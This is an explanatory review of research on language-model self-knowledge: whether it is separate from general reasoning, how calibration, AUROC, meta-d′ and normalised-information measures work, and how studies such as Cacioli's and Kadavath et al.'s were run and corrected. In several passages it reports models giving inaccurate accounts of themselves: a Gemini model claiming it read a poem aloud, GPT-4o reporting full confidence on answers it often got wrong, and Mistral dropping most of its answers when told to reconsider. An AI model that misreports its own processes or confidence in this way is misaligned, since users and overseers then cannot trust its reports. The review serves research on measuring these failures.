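# Self-knowledge and general reasoning in language models: whether they are separate abilities, and whether scaling improves both

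## What self-knowledge means for a language model, and what would make it separate from reasoning

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, have learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text a user gives them. Most of a model's output is about the world, but some is about the model itself, such as statements that it is fairly sure of a date, cannot open a certain kind of file, or would refuse a certain request. Self-knowledge is any true information that a model has about itself and can use, whether it concerns the model's knowledge, abilities, future behavior or current state.

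If two models answer the same number of questions correctly, the one that can flag its own mistakes is more useful to users. Researchers disagree about whether self-knowledge is a separate ability or simply develops as models gain general capability, which is what a model's scores on many different benchmarks (standard tests) have in common. Much of what those benchmarks test is reasoning, the ability to draw valid conclusions.

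### Monitoring and control

Psychologists have studied self-knowledge in people since the 1970s under the name of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Flavell's *Metacognition and cognitive monitoring* (1979) separated metacognitive knowledge from metacognitive experiences. Metacognitive knowledge consists of a person's stored beliefs about people as thinkers, about tasks and about strategies, such as the belief that they are bad with names. Metacognitive experiences occur during a task and often concern how well it is going, such as the feeling that a name is on the tip of one's tongue. The distinction also applies to language models, since a model could hold the general belief that language models get obscure dates wrong and separately carry some sign that a particular date may be wrong.

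Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide thinking into an object level, where reading or remembering happens, and a meta level, which holds a continually updated model of the object level. Monitoring sends information up to the meta level and control sends it back down, which they compare to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive Aspects of Memory*, gives the example of a student preparing for an exam, who reads, fills gaps by inference and memorises while tracking their progress and adjusting how they study, such as by rereading a chapter they have not absorbed.

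Monitoring can exist without control. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but cannot affect it. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues warn that a language model may likewise represent information about the quality of its answer without reliably acting on it. An experimenter who looks only at the model's behavior could then miss its self-knowledge.

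Nelson and Narens also wanted psychologists to treat people's reports about their own minds as data that need an explanation. They compared this to the way a specialist in optics examines a telescope to find out what it gets right and where it distorts, whereas early astronomers took the view through it as true. This caution is even more necessary for language models, because their training text is full of human descriptions of inner life, which a model can imitate whether or not anything inside it corresponds to them.

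The word "metacognition" has taken on a looser meaning in computer science. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), finds no agreed definition, and researchers apply the term to anything from a confidence score to a model's revision of its own draft. "Self-knowledge" is narrower and covers the monitoring half of metacognition, along with whether the model can use the information that monitoring provides.

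### Where a model's information about itself could come from

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, a training program adjusts the model's parameters, billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in books, websites and computer code. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant using example answers, human feedback or reinforcement learning, a method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Reasoning models learn in post-training to write out intermediate steps, sometimes at great length, before answering.

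At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token. If "Paris" gets 0.97 after a question about the capital of France, that probability can serve as a measure of the model's confidence without asking it. It may not match what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is. To get these probabilities, the model computes activations, which are long lists of numbers that encode the text as it passes through the model's layers. Activations change with every token, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed from one conversation to the next.

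A true statement by a model about itself can come from several sources, and it looks the same whichever one produced it. The pretraining text may have included articles about what language models are bad at, or developers may have taught the model the statement during post-training. The model may also be drawing on its activations, or reading what it just wrote, which anyone else could also do.

### Four kinds of self-knowledge

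One kind of self-knowledge is knowing whether one's answer is right. A model has it if it expresses doubt about its wrong answers more often than about its right ones. Suppose a user asks when a local bridge opened, and the model answers "1931" but adds that it is unsure. If the year is wrong, that single case is still little evidence of self-knowledge, because the model may express doubt just as often when it is right.

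Self-knowledge includes knowing what one can do. For example, before handing over a contract, a user might ask whether the model can translate it into Welsh without serious errors. The model has to judge this before it has a translation to inspect. In their work on people, Nelson and Narens distinguished this kind of judgement, which they called prospective monitoring, from retrospective monitoring, which comes after an attempt.

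*Predicting one's behaviour.* A shop owner asks a model whether it would offer a refund if an angry customer demanded one, then tests it with such a demand. The prediction is accurate if it matches what the model does, even if that behaviour is wrong.

One kind of self-knowledge is the ability to report one's own internal states. Such a report is true only if it matches something that happened inside the model. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked one of Google's Gemini models to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing.

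Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, express the difference between predicting behaviour and reporting internal states in symbols. The model's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it produces token a after the text s. To predict its own behaviour, a model has to compute some function f(π(a|s), s), such as the second word of the reply it would give to s. To report its internal states, it has to compute f(θ, π(a|s), s), where θ stands for the parameters, since activations depend on the parameters as well as on the text. Naphade and colleagues don't let the model write out any steps before it replies, because it could then compose the whole reply and copy the second word from it, which takes no knowledge of the policy.

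Researchers disagree about how strict to be about such shortcuts. Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. The elephant account probably fails that test. They do accept a case in which a Gemini model correctly judged that its sampling temperature was low, based on the consistency of its recent replies. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, so it had affected the judgement by shaping those replies. But anyone who read the same replies could have drawn the same conclusion. A narrower definition of introspection excludes this case because it requires self-knowledge to come from the model's internal states rather than from general knowledge or from reading its own output. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes a similarly strict standard for metacognition as a whole, under which the model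 must have privileged access, meaning information about itself that outsiders lack.

A model that has one of the four kinds of self-knowledge does not necessarily have the others, so a finding about one kind may not apply to the rest. Nelson and Narens thought it likely that several dimensions underlie people's different self-judgements. For language models, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) raises the possibility that some kinds share mechanisms, in particular describing habits acquired in training and detecting changes to internal states.

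### Three senses of "separate"

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind divide cognition into ten faculties, with reasoning and metacognition as separate entries. Their list covers what a system can accomplish, not how, and they expect the faculties to overlap and build on one another. Separate entries are a sensible way to organise tests, but they do not settle whether the two abilities are separate in actual models. "Separate" can mean at least three things here.

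Self-knowledge is *statistically* separate if models of equal general capability differ in it. To test this, researchers can measure both in many models and calculate how much of the variation in self-knowledge general capability does not explain. Some of this remaining variation will be measurement noise, so the differences must recur on new questions.

Self-knowledge is *causally* separate from reasoning if someone can change one without changing the other. A developer might train a model to state its confidence more accurately without changing its scores on reasoning tests, or raise those scores without making its stated confidence more informative. We learn little from a training run that changes both, because a single run can change many things at once.

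Self-knowledge is *mechanistically* separate from reasoning if it runs on its own processes inside the model. Behaviour alone cannot establish this. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish behavioural, representational and mechanistic evidence, and their textbook illustrates the three with a small model trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers can check whether the model's moves are legal, then whether the board position can be read from its activations. Finally, they can overwrite the encoded position and see whether the next move suits the altered board. To test self-knowledge in the same way, researchers would look for an internal signal of doubt, alter it, and see whether the model's stated confidence changes while its answers stay the same.

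Two abilities can be separate in some senses but not others. Suppose a car maker fits more accurate fuel gauges to its more powerful cars. A buyer who knows a car's power can then predict its gauge's accuracy, so the two are not statistically separate. But the gauge has its own parts and wiring, and a mechanic can unplug it without stopping the engine.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose two models have identical test scores, and each can judge its own answers only by their token probabilities. Post-training rewarded confident wording in just one of them, and that model now claims certainty about everything. The models differ in self-knowledge despite equal capability, and a little more training might close the gap without changing the test scores. Still, the probabilities are part of producing an answer, so neither model has a process devoted to monitoring, unless the choice of words counts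 as one.

### Three hypotheses

According to the *by-product hypothesis*, self-knowledge comes with general capability. A fair argument for it is that checking an answer takes much of the same knowledge as finding it, so a model that cannot do long division is poorly equipped to notice a mistake in it. On this view, self-knowledge should rise as models grow, roughly in step with their test scores. A model's general capability would be enough to forecast its self-knowledge, and learning who built the model or how they trained it would improve the forecast very little. The hypothesis rules out a large statistical separation between the two abilities, but self-knowledge could still have its own machinery if that machinery improved along with general capability.

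The *partial-independence hypothesis* holds that self-knowledge depends partly on general capability and partly on training. A model can be poor at a task and still know that it is. If this hypothesis is right, it is uncertain how much self-knowledge a model gains from scale alone. Models of the same size from different developers may differ widely in self-knowledge, and post-training that favours confident-sounding answers could lower it even as test scores rise. Self-knowledge might therefore rise, stall or fall from one generation of models to the next.

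The most deflationary view, the *shared-difficulty hypothesis*, holds that apparent self-knowledge is general knowledge of which questions are hard for language models. Without consulting anything about itself, any model can mark a question about the population of an obscure village in 1950 as risky. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that lower confidence on hard-looking questions may make a model more reliable in practice "without reflecting any self-knowledge". *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that models lack special information about their own correctness.

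*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) defines individuated metacognition as a model's ability to assess its own capabilities question by question without using them. The assessment must be specific to that model and go beyond what a signal shared by all models would explain.

Under the shared-difficulty hypothesis, apparent self-knowledge would still grow with size, because larger models should judge difficulty better. But one model's confidence would predict another model's mistakes about as well as its own, and would help little on questions that one model gets right and a comparable model gets wrong. A new model that relied on text about language models might also tend to describe its predecessors, because most of that text was written before the new model existed.

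Researchers who study animal behaviour have had a similar debate. Some animals behave as if they monitor their own uncertainty, but critics replied that the animals could be reacting to the task rather than to any state of their own. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) draws this parallel and observes that progress in the animal debate required both behavioural and neural evidence.

Self-knowledge scores that rise with model size fit all three hypotheses, so they do little to decide between them. Better evidence comes from comparing equally capable models with each other, a model with itself before and after a specific change, and a model with an outside observer who sees the same questions. Whether self-knowledge is separate from reasoning may also depend on the kind of self-knowledge. Knowing which questions are hard could explain much of a model's success in doubting its wrong answers, but it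 would not obviously help the model detect something in its own activations.

### What "scaling improves it" could mean

In the strict sense, scaling is growth in parameters, training data or training computation. The cleanest way to study its effect is to compare several sizes of one model family trained the same way. People also say that models have "scaled" when they mean that this year's are better than last year's. A newer release may be larger or smaller than the model it replaces, and it usually differs in its data and post-training as well. Its training text is also likely to contain more about what language models can and cannot do, which by itself could raise apparent self-knowledge.

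Longer reasoning at run time leaves the parameters unchanged, but the model writes more before it answers. This can change what is being studied. Suppose a user asks a reasoning model whether it could solve a certain equation. The model may solve the equation in its intermediate steps, see that the solution works, and reply "yes". The reply is correct and perhaps useful, but it reports on a finished attempt. Moran and Whiting exclude such cases by requiring that a model assess its capabilities without exercising them. The exclusion matters in practice to a user who wants to know whether a week-long job is worth starting, because a model that must do the job to find out can't answer in advance.

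## Measuring self-knowledge apart from accuracy

Knowing whether one's answer is right is the easiest kind of self-knowledge to measure. An experimenter asks a model a few thousand questions, notes its confidence in each answer, and marks the answers right or wrong. Turning these results into a score for self-knowledge is harder, because most available scores also change with accuracy. A model that gets better at the task can therefore seem to have gained self-knowledge when it hasn't. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* warns that measured metacognition may be high by accident on an easy task.

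### Calibration error and the Brier score

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of it. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

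Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and the sum runs over all the bins. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses two imaginary models to show what expected calibration error (ECE) leaves out. Model A is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, so its ECE is 0. Model B is right 80% of the time, and its confidence is 95% whenever it is right and 60% whenever it is wrong. B is therefore underconfident by 5 points on four fifths of its answers and overconfident by 60 points on the rest, which gives an ECE of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16. A has the better ECE, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. A user of B could discard every answer marked 60% and be left with no mistakes. A can get its perfect score just by reporting its average accuracy on this kind of question.

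The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950, skips the bins and averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − a_i)²

In this formula, c_i is the confidence in answer i, and a_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower Brier score is better. B's score of 0.074 is slightly better than A's 0.090, but the result depends on how often each model is right. If A moved to easier questions, got 99% of them right and always gave 99% confidence, its score would drop to about 0.01, but its confidence would still not indicate which answers were right.

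The Brier score equals reliability (squared miscalibration) minus resolution (how much accuracy differs between confidence levels) plus uncertainty, which is p(1 − p) for a model that is right with probability p. A's score consists entirely of uncertainty, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. B's score is 0.074 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.074. This split separates B's useful confidence from its poor calibration, but Cacioli objects that none of the three parts shows how much resolution to expect from a model with a given accuracy.

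### AUROC

Discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible threshold. The area under it has a simple meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the chance that the right one had the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

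AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

A always says the same thing, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. B's is 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not on how high they are. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe a respondent who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. The respondent's AUROC is perfect, but anyone who trusted the 99% scores would be badly misled. This is a reason to report calibration alongside AUROC.

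The more serious problem in separating self-knowledge from reasoning is that a model often uses the same evidence to choose its answer and to set its confidence. If it has better evidence about the task, its confidence will usually be more informative too, even if it monitors itself no better. Two models with different AUROCs may therefore differ only in how good they are at the task.

### Correcting for task performance

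Psychologists ran into this problem long before language models existed, and their standard remedy comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from which answer they lean towards. It applies to tasks with two possible answers. In one of Servajean and Servajean's tasks, a model reads a sentence and decides whether someone has deleted a "the" from it. The theory supposes that each sentence produces some amount of evidence for a deletion. The evidence varies around one average for intact sentences and around a higher average for damaged ones, and the model answers "deleted" when it passes a cut-off. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

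d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of damaged sentences that the model identifies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact ones that it calls damaged. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

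An answer is more likely to be right the farther the evidence lies from the cut-off, so an ideal observer would base its confidence on that distance. Two hypothetical models that do this, with no bias towards either answer, can still differ in AUROC. One with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of about 0.66, while one with a d′ of 2 is right 84% of the time and has an AUROC of about 0.80. Both make full use of their evidence, so the gap in AUROC comes entirely from the difference in their d′ on the task.

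Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the experimenter actually collected. Dividing it by the real d′ gives a measure of metacognitive efficiency:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

Both of the imaginary models have an M-ratio of 1. If a third model had a d′ of 2 but its confidence ratings looked like those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.4, its M-ratio would be 1.4/2, or 0.7, because its confidence ratings would not reflect some of the evidence behind its answers.

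Servajean and Servajean tested this on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Besides spotting deletions, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative and whether it came from speech or writing. The sentiment task used 20,000 sentences and the other two used 10,000 each. After each answer, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so all three models' ratings reflected much, but not all, of the evidence behind their answers.

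Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC tended to rise with d′ (rank correlation 0.9). GPT-5's AUROC varied across tasks, but its M-ratio did not vary significantly. Mistral on the speech-or-writing task had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on the sentiment task. When the three models did the same task, though, AUROC and M-ratio mostly agreed. AUROC is most misleading when researchers compare results on tasks of different difficulty, or models of very different strength, which scaling studies compare by design.

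Even on two-way tasks, the correction may be incomplete. Servajean and Servajean report that recent work has challenged the assumption that the M-ratio is independent of d′ and of a general tendency towards high or low ratings. They also cite Dobromir Rahnev, who compared measures and concluded that the ratio was still a good default. We also can't tell from a low M-ratio where the information was lost. A model might evaluate its own evidence poorly, or evaluate it well but then output "95" because it usually does.

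In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues adapted the idea for ordinary multiple-choice tests. They turn each question into several two-option questions by pairing the right option with each wrong one, in both orders, and ask the model for an answer and a confidence. They compute d from the answers alone, then look for the value d* that best reproduces the pattern of confidence, assuming that accuracy rises with every step up in confidence. The score, d*/d, is closely related to the M-ratio.

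Their main argument for the method is that it gives nearly the same result whatever the subject. When GPT-3.5 simply stated its confidence, its score stayed between 0.319 and 0.328 on eight datasets that ranged from school mathematics to medicine and business ethics. Its AUROC varied much more, with a spread they put at 73% of the average. That figure is puzzling, because a spread that large is possible only if some AUROCs were far below 0.5.

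Stability is weak evidence, however. A good measure should not vary with the difficulty of the task, but it should vary with real differences in self-knowledge between subjects, and a model probably does not monitor itself equally well in algebra and in ethics. Servajean and Servajean found that Mistral's M-ratio in the sentiment task differed by 0.13 and 0.20 from its ratios in the other two tasks. Wang and colleagues' score does differ between models, which counts in its favour. It averaged 0.32 for LLaMA2-70B, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.55 for GPT-4, and it rose and fell with the models' results on a separate test of when to decline a question.

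### Open-ended questions

Most questions people ask a chatbot have more than two possible answers. A question about who painted a certain portrait, for example, doesn't give the model two kinds of stimulus to tell apart, so there is no d′ in the original sense. Researchers can still calculate a d′ by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus and the model's confidence as its response. Cacioli objects that d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table, which counts right and wrong answers at each level of confidence. Their ratio therefore divides a quantity by something very close to itself and is near 1 for any model.

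The little variation that remains arises because the method assumes that confidence varies as much among right answers as among wrong ones, and models violate this assumption to different degrees. In Cacioli's data, the M-ratios from this procedure had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the size of the violation. Servajean and Servajean are more permissive. They note that researchers can apply meta-d′ to open answers by relabeling them as right or wrong, but they accept that some of its assumptions may then fail.

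Cacioli's replacement, which he takes from the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, is normalised metacognitive information:

normalised information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct), the entropy of correctness, is how uncertain an observer is about whether an answer is right before seeing the model's confidence. For a model that is right with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. I(correct; confidence), the mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty goes away once the observer sees the confidence. Model B's entropy is 0.72 bits, and seeing its confidence removes all of it, so its score is 1. Seeing Model A's confidence removes none of the uncertainty, so its score is 0.

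Real models fall in between, and their scores can look surprisingly low. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, and says "sure" on 60 of those 80 and on 5 of its 20 mistakes. Its answers are right 92% of the time when it says "sure" and 57% of the time when it doesn't. Its AUROC is 0.75, but its normalised information is only 0.17.

The measure works with any number of possible answers and does not assume normal distributions. Small samples inflate it because chance patterns look like information, but a researcher can correct for this by shuffling the confidence values among the answers many times, measuring how much information the shuffled data appear to contain, and subtracting that amount.

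But this measure lacks much of what made meta-d′ attractive, because it adjusts for how often a model is right but not for how hard its mistakes are to spot. A weak model makes many obvious errors with low confidence, while a strong model's remaining errors may be near misses, where high confidence was reasonable. The strong model could then score lower even if it monitored itself just as well. Dayan has a version that would correct for this, but it needs a d′, which open-ended questions do not provide. None of these measures can show whether confidence reflects something about the model itself or cues to difficulty that every model shares.

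### A study corrected twice

Cacioli's own study is the largest attempt to apply these ideas to open-ended questions, and it has changed its conclusions twice. He tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the base version of the same model (before post-training), Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each answered 5,000 trivia questions from a dataset called TriviaQA and 3,000 questions from another called Natural Questions. It did so at seven sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, which makes 224,000 answers in all. He measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer:

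confidence = (1/L) × Σ log p(t_i | t_<i)

L is the number of tokens in the answer, and each term is the log probability the model assigned to token t_i given the tokens before it.

Cacioli used the M-ratio in the first version of the study, but later withdrew it because his questions were open-ended and the ratio was close to 1 by construction. According to Liu and colleagues, the first version reported that models differed considerably in efficiency even when they did equally well on the task, and that the M-ratio ranked them in exactly the reverse order of AUROC. If the measure had been valid, this would have been a strong argument for measuring efficiency, since people relying on AUROC would have chosen the wrong models.

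The second version used normalised information, which reversed the ranking and put the models in the same order as AUROC. On the trivia questions, Mistral was the least accurate (42.7%) but had the most informative confidence (0.328), while Gemma was the most accurate (60.0%) and had the least informative (0.143). The two Llama models fell between them on both measures, and the rank correlation between accuracy and information was −1.00. Natural Questions gave the same ordering. Cacioli noted that the result could come from the difference between blatant errors and near misses, and he did not call it a separation between accuracy and metacognition.

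The next problem was that the scoring program accepted an answer only if it matched a listed answer exactly or nearly so. Such a program can reject a whole sentence that contains the right name, so it penalised the most verbose of the four models more than the others. This kind of fault can lower a model's measured accuracy and also make the model seem to know when it is wrong. If long answers have a different average token probability from short ones, confidence will help to predict which answers the program rejects.

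After Cacioli corrected the scorer, the rank correlation between accuracy and information weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and to 0.00 on Natural Questions. Cacioli no longer claims that the two are inversely related. Mistral's figures changed the most. Its score on history and politics questions, for example, fell from 0.308 to 0.192, while the base Llama model's rose slightly.

With only four models, even a rank correlation of −0.80 would have been weak evidence. The correlation is 1 − Σd²/10, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Of the 24 possible orders of four models, one matches the accuracy ranking perfectly, and three differ from it only by swapping two neighbours, which gives 0.80. Reversing these four orders gives one correlation of −1 and three of −0.80. Chance alone would therefore produce a correlation of 0.80 or stronger, in either direction, a third of the time,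 and a perfect one in either direction one time in twelve. A second dataset adds less evidence than it seems to, because it tests the same four models.

Human judges checked 630 responses from seven models without knowing which model wrote each one, and found that 18.4% of the answers the corrected program had rejected were right. This error rate was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others. Cacioli warns against reading much into small differences in the rankings. Such errors can also distort any correlation across models.

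The findings that still hold are more modest. Confidence is almost twice as informative in the highest-scoring of the four models as in the lowest, and Gemma comes last on both datasets. Scores also vary by subject. Science and technology is the weakest of six trivia categories for all four models, while the strongest is popular culture for three of them and sports for the instruction-tuned Llama. Gemma's scores range from 0.079 to 0.275 across categories, so a single average would be a poor guide to how far a user could trust its confidence on a science question.

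In this study, varying the temperature came closest to changing accuracy without changing self-knowledge. Accuracy fell for all four models as temperature rose. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, normalised information hardly changed for three of them, with a range of 0.009 for Mistral, 0.016 for the instruction-tuned Llama and 0.027 for Gemma. For the base Llama the range was 0.103, and its confidence became more informative as its accuracy fell. Strictly by the definition, three of the models show a causal separation, but it is shallow because temperature only changes how the program picks words from the model's probabilities, not what the model has learned.

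Cacioli also calculated how accurate each model would be if it answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident. Accuracy would rise from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base Llama, from 58.4% to 82.8% for the instruction-tuned Llama, and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. Across the four models, the gain follows normalised information exactly. He argues that accuracy confounds this measure less because he compares each model with itself.

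That is only partly true, because a model's accuracy limits how much it can gain. Gemma could have improved by at most 37 points, to 100%, whereas the base Llama had room for almost 48. The instruction-tuned Llama achieved 59% of its possible gain, the base Llama 55% and Gemma 47%. Gemma is still behind both Llamas, but the Llamas have changed places. Final accuracy may matter more to a user, and Gemma's is higher than the base Llama's.

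Reviews written before the corrections still repeat the old findings. Liu and colleagues' survey cites the reversed rankings of AUROC and M-ratio as evidence that people should choose models by M-ratio when confidence matters. It also repeats the conclusion that post-training may harm metacognitive efficiency in science. The corrected data give that conclusion some support. The instruction-tuned Llama scores 0.140 on science and technology and the base version scores 0.256, which is the base model's largest lead in any category. But this is only one pair of models, and the instruction-tuned version does better in popular culture and sports. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), a study of compressed models, also relies on the M-ratio and cites the early domain results.

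### Stated confidence and token probabilities

All these measures use confidence scores, which can come from a model's stated confidence or from its token probabilities. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the two do not measure the same thing.

Token probabilities can take any value, but they are unavailable for many commercial models, and they reflect wording as well as knowledge. If a model is certain who the president was but could equally well write "Kennedy", "John F. Kennedy" or "JFK", it divides its probability among the three. Cacioli accepts that his confidence measure actually measures fluency. He treats it as monitoring only in the functional sense that an internal signal distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

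Any chatbot can state its confidence, and this is the confidence users see, but models use very few numbers to express it. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of each model's ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Gemini gave a rating of exactly 100 on 68.4% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. With so few values in use, most of the bins used to calculate calibration error are empty, and the result depends heavily on where the bin edges fall.

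In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) gave two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, 250 questions about whether an argument was logically valid. Both models reported a confidence of 100 on every answer, although they got roughly a third of them wrong. Like Model A's confidence, theirs never varied, so it had an AUROC of 0.5 and couldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Unlike Model A's, it was also poorly calibrated. The models may have had some internal sign of doubt, but none showed in the confidence they reported. Pawitan and Holmes also found that token probabilities only partly explained the confidence that models expressed.

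Dai and Wang also varied the rating scale. Changing it from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the M-ratio for every model, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick, while accuracy stayed about the same. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and gave the lowest meta-d′ for every model. The models still favored round numbers on unusual ranges such as 0 to 73, and their ratings still clustered near the top when the scale ran from 60 to 100.

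Cacioli's objection seems to apply to these M-ratios, even though many of the questions were multiple-choice, because Dai and Wang compute both d′ and meta-d′ from how often right and wrong answers exceed a confidence threshold. Their meta-d′ is better read as a measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers at one threshold. It too was highest on the 0-to-20 scale, though part of that gain might come from where the threshold falls among the confidence values a model gives most often. Still, changing the scale should not change a model's self-knowledge, so a measure that shifts with the scale partly reflects how the model reports its confidence.

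Liu and colleagues compare Dai and Wang's M-ratios, which run from 0.62 to 0.92 on the standard scale, with values of about 0.85 to 1.05 for token probabilities, and take the difference as a sign that the method matters. They describe the higher values as coming from token probabilities in small open models and credit them to Wang and colleagues, who used neither. That description fits the first version of Cacioli's study much better. If the values come from that study, they are close to 1 because of how they were calculated, and the comparison is not evidence about token probabilities.

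Experiments that keep the model fixed give better evidence that the method matters. A third way to measure confidence is to see whether a model keeps its answer when asked to reconsider. Pawitan and Holmes told Mistral Large 2 to "think again carefully" about its answers to questions on cause and effect, and it kept 13% of them. When they first asked for a confidence score, and then explained that they always ask for a double-check, it kept 98%.

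Wang and colleagues compared six methods of measuring GPT-3.5's confidence, using the same questions and the same efficiency score. Asking the model for a number gave 0.32. Asking it to list several candidate answers with a probability for each gave 0.53, and repeating the question and counting how often the answers agreed gave 0.60. The range was wider for GPT-4, from 0.36 for asking for a number to 0.72 for agreement between repeated answers. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on every method used for both, but comparing GPT-3.5's score for agreement with GPT-4's score for asking for a number would have reversed the ranking.

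## Whether larger and newer models judge their own answers better

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured confidence the same way in four models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained all four on the same amount of text, and most of the tests used them before any post-training, which makes this an unusually clean test of the effect of size. However, the largest model is small by today's standards.

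### Asking a model whether its answer is true

The researchers had a model answer a question, then put the question and answer into a new prompt and asked whether the proposed answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "true". The researchers did not tell the model that it had written the answer. The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, short computer programs, and Lambada, a test in which the model fills in a missing word at the end of a passage.

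Without examples in the prompt, the models assigned most answers a P(True) near 50%. Adding twenty solved examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing a model five of its own answers to a question before asking it to judge one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

Larger models evaluated their own answers better in almost every case. Answers that a model rated as more likely true than false (P(True) above 0.5) were right much more often than answers in general, and this gap widened as models grew. Kadavath and colleagues conclude that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

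The widening gap is weak evidence that larger models judge their answers better, because the gap also depends on how often a model is right. A filter that doubles the share of right answers adds 2 points for a model that is right 2% of the time, but 30 points for one that is right 30% of the time. Brier scores can have the opposite problem and make small models look better at judging their answers than they are. On the programming problems, the smallest models had good Brier scores because nearly all their programs failed, and predicting failure every time then scores well.

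Another of their results is more convincing. Models of every size were better at sorting right from wrong answers when smaller models had written them. Large models therefore have a harder task than small models when rating their own answers, yet they still did better. The study did not correct for task performance, so it cannot show how much of this advantage came from knowing more about the subject.

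### Predicting success from the question alone

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before attempting a question, whether they would answer it correctly. They called this confidence P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they collected 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. They then added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole network to predict the label from the question.

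The trained model's P(IK) could change when the prompt included new information. The 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although the P(IK) training had not included any articles.

Generalizing to new kinds of task was harder. The table gives the AUROC of the largest model's P(IK) after training on trivia only and after training on every listed task except the word problems.

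| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| Lambada (missing word) | 0.606 | 0.853 |

After training on trivia alone, the model gave low scores to almost every Lambada question, whether or not it could answer it. On arithmetic, it ranked the questions very well by whether it could answer them, but its Brier score of 0.194 was much worse than the 0.042 it reached after training on arithmetic. Larger models transferred better, with AUROC generally rising with size on arithmetic, Python functions and Lambada. The word problems show no size trend because they were too hard for the smaller models.

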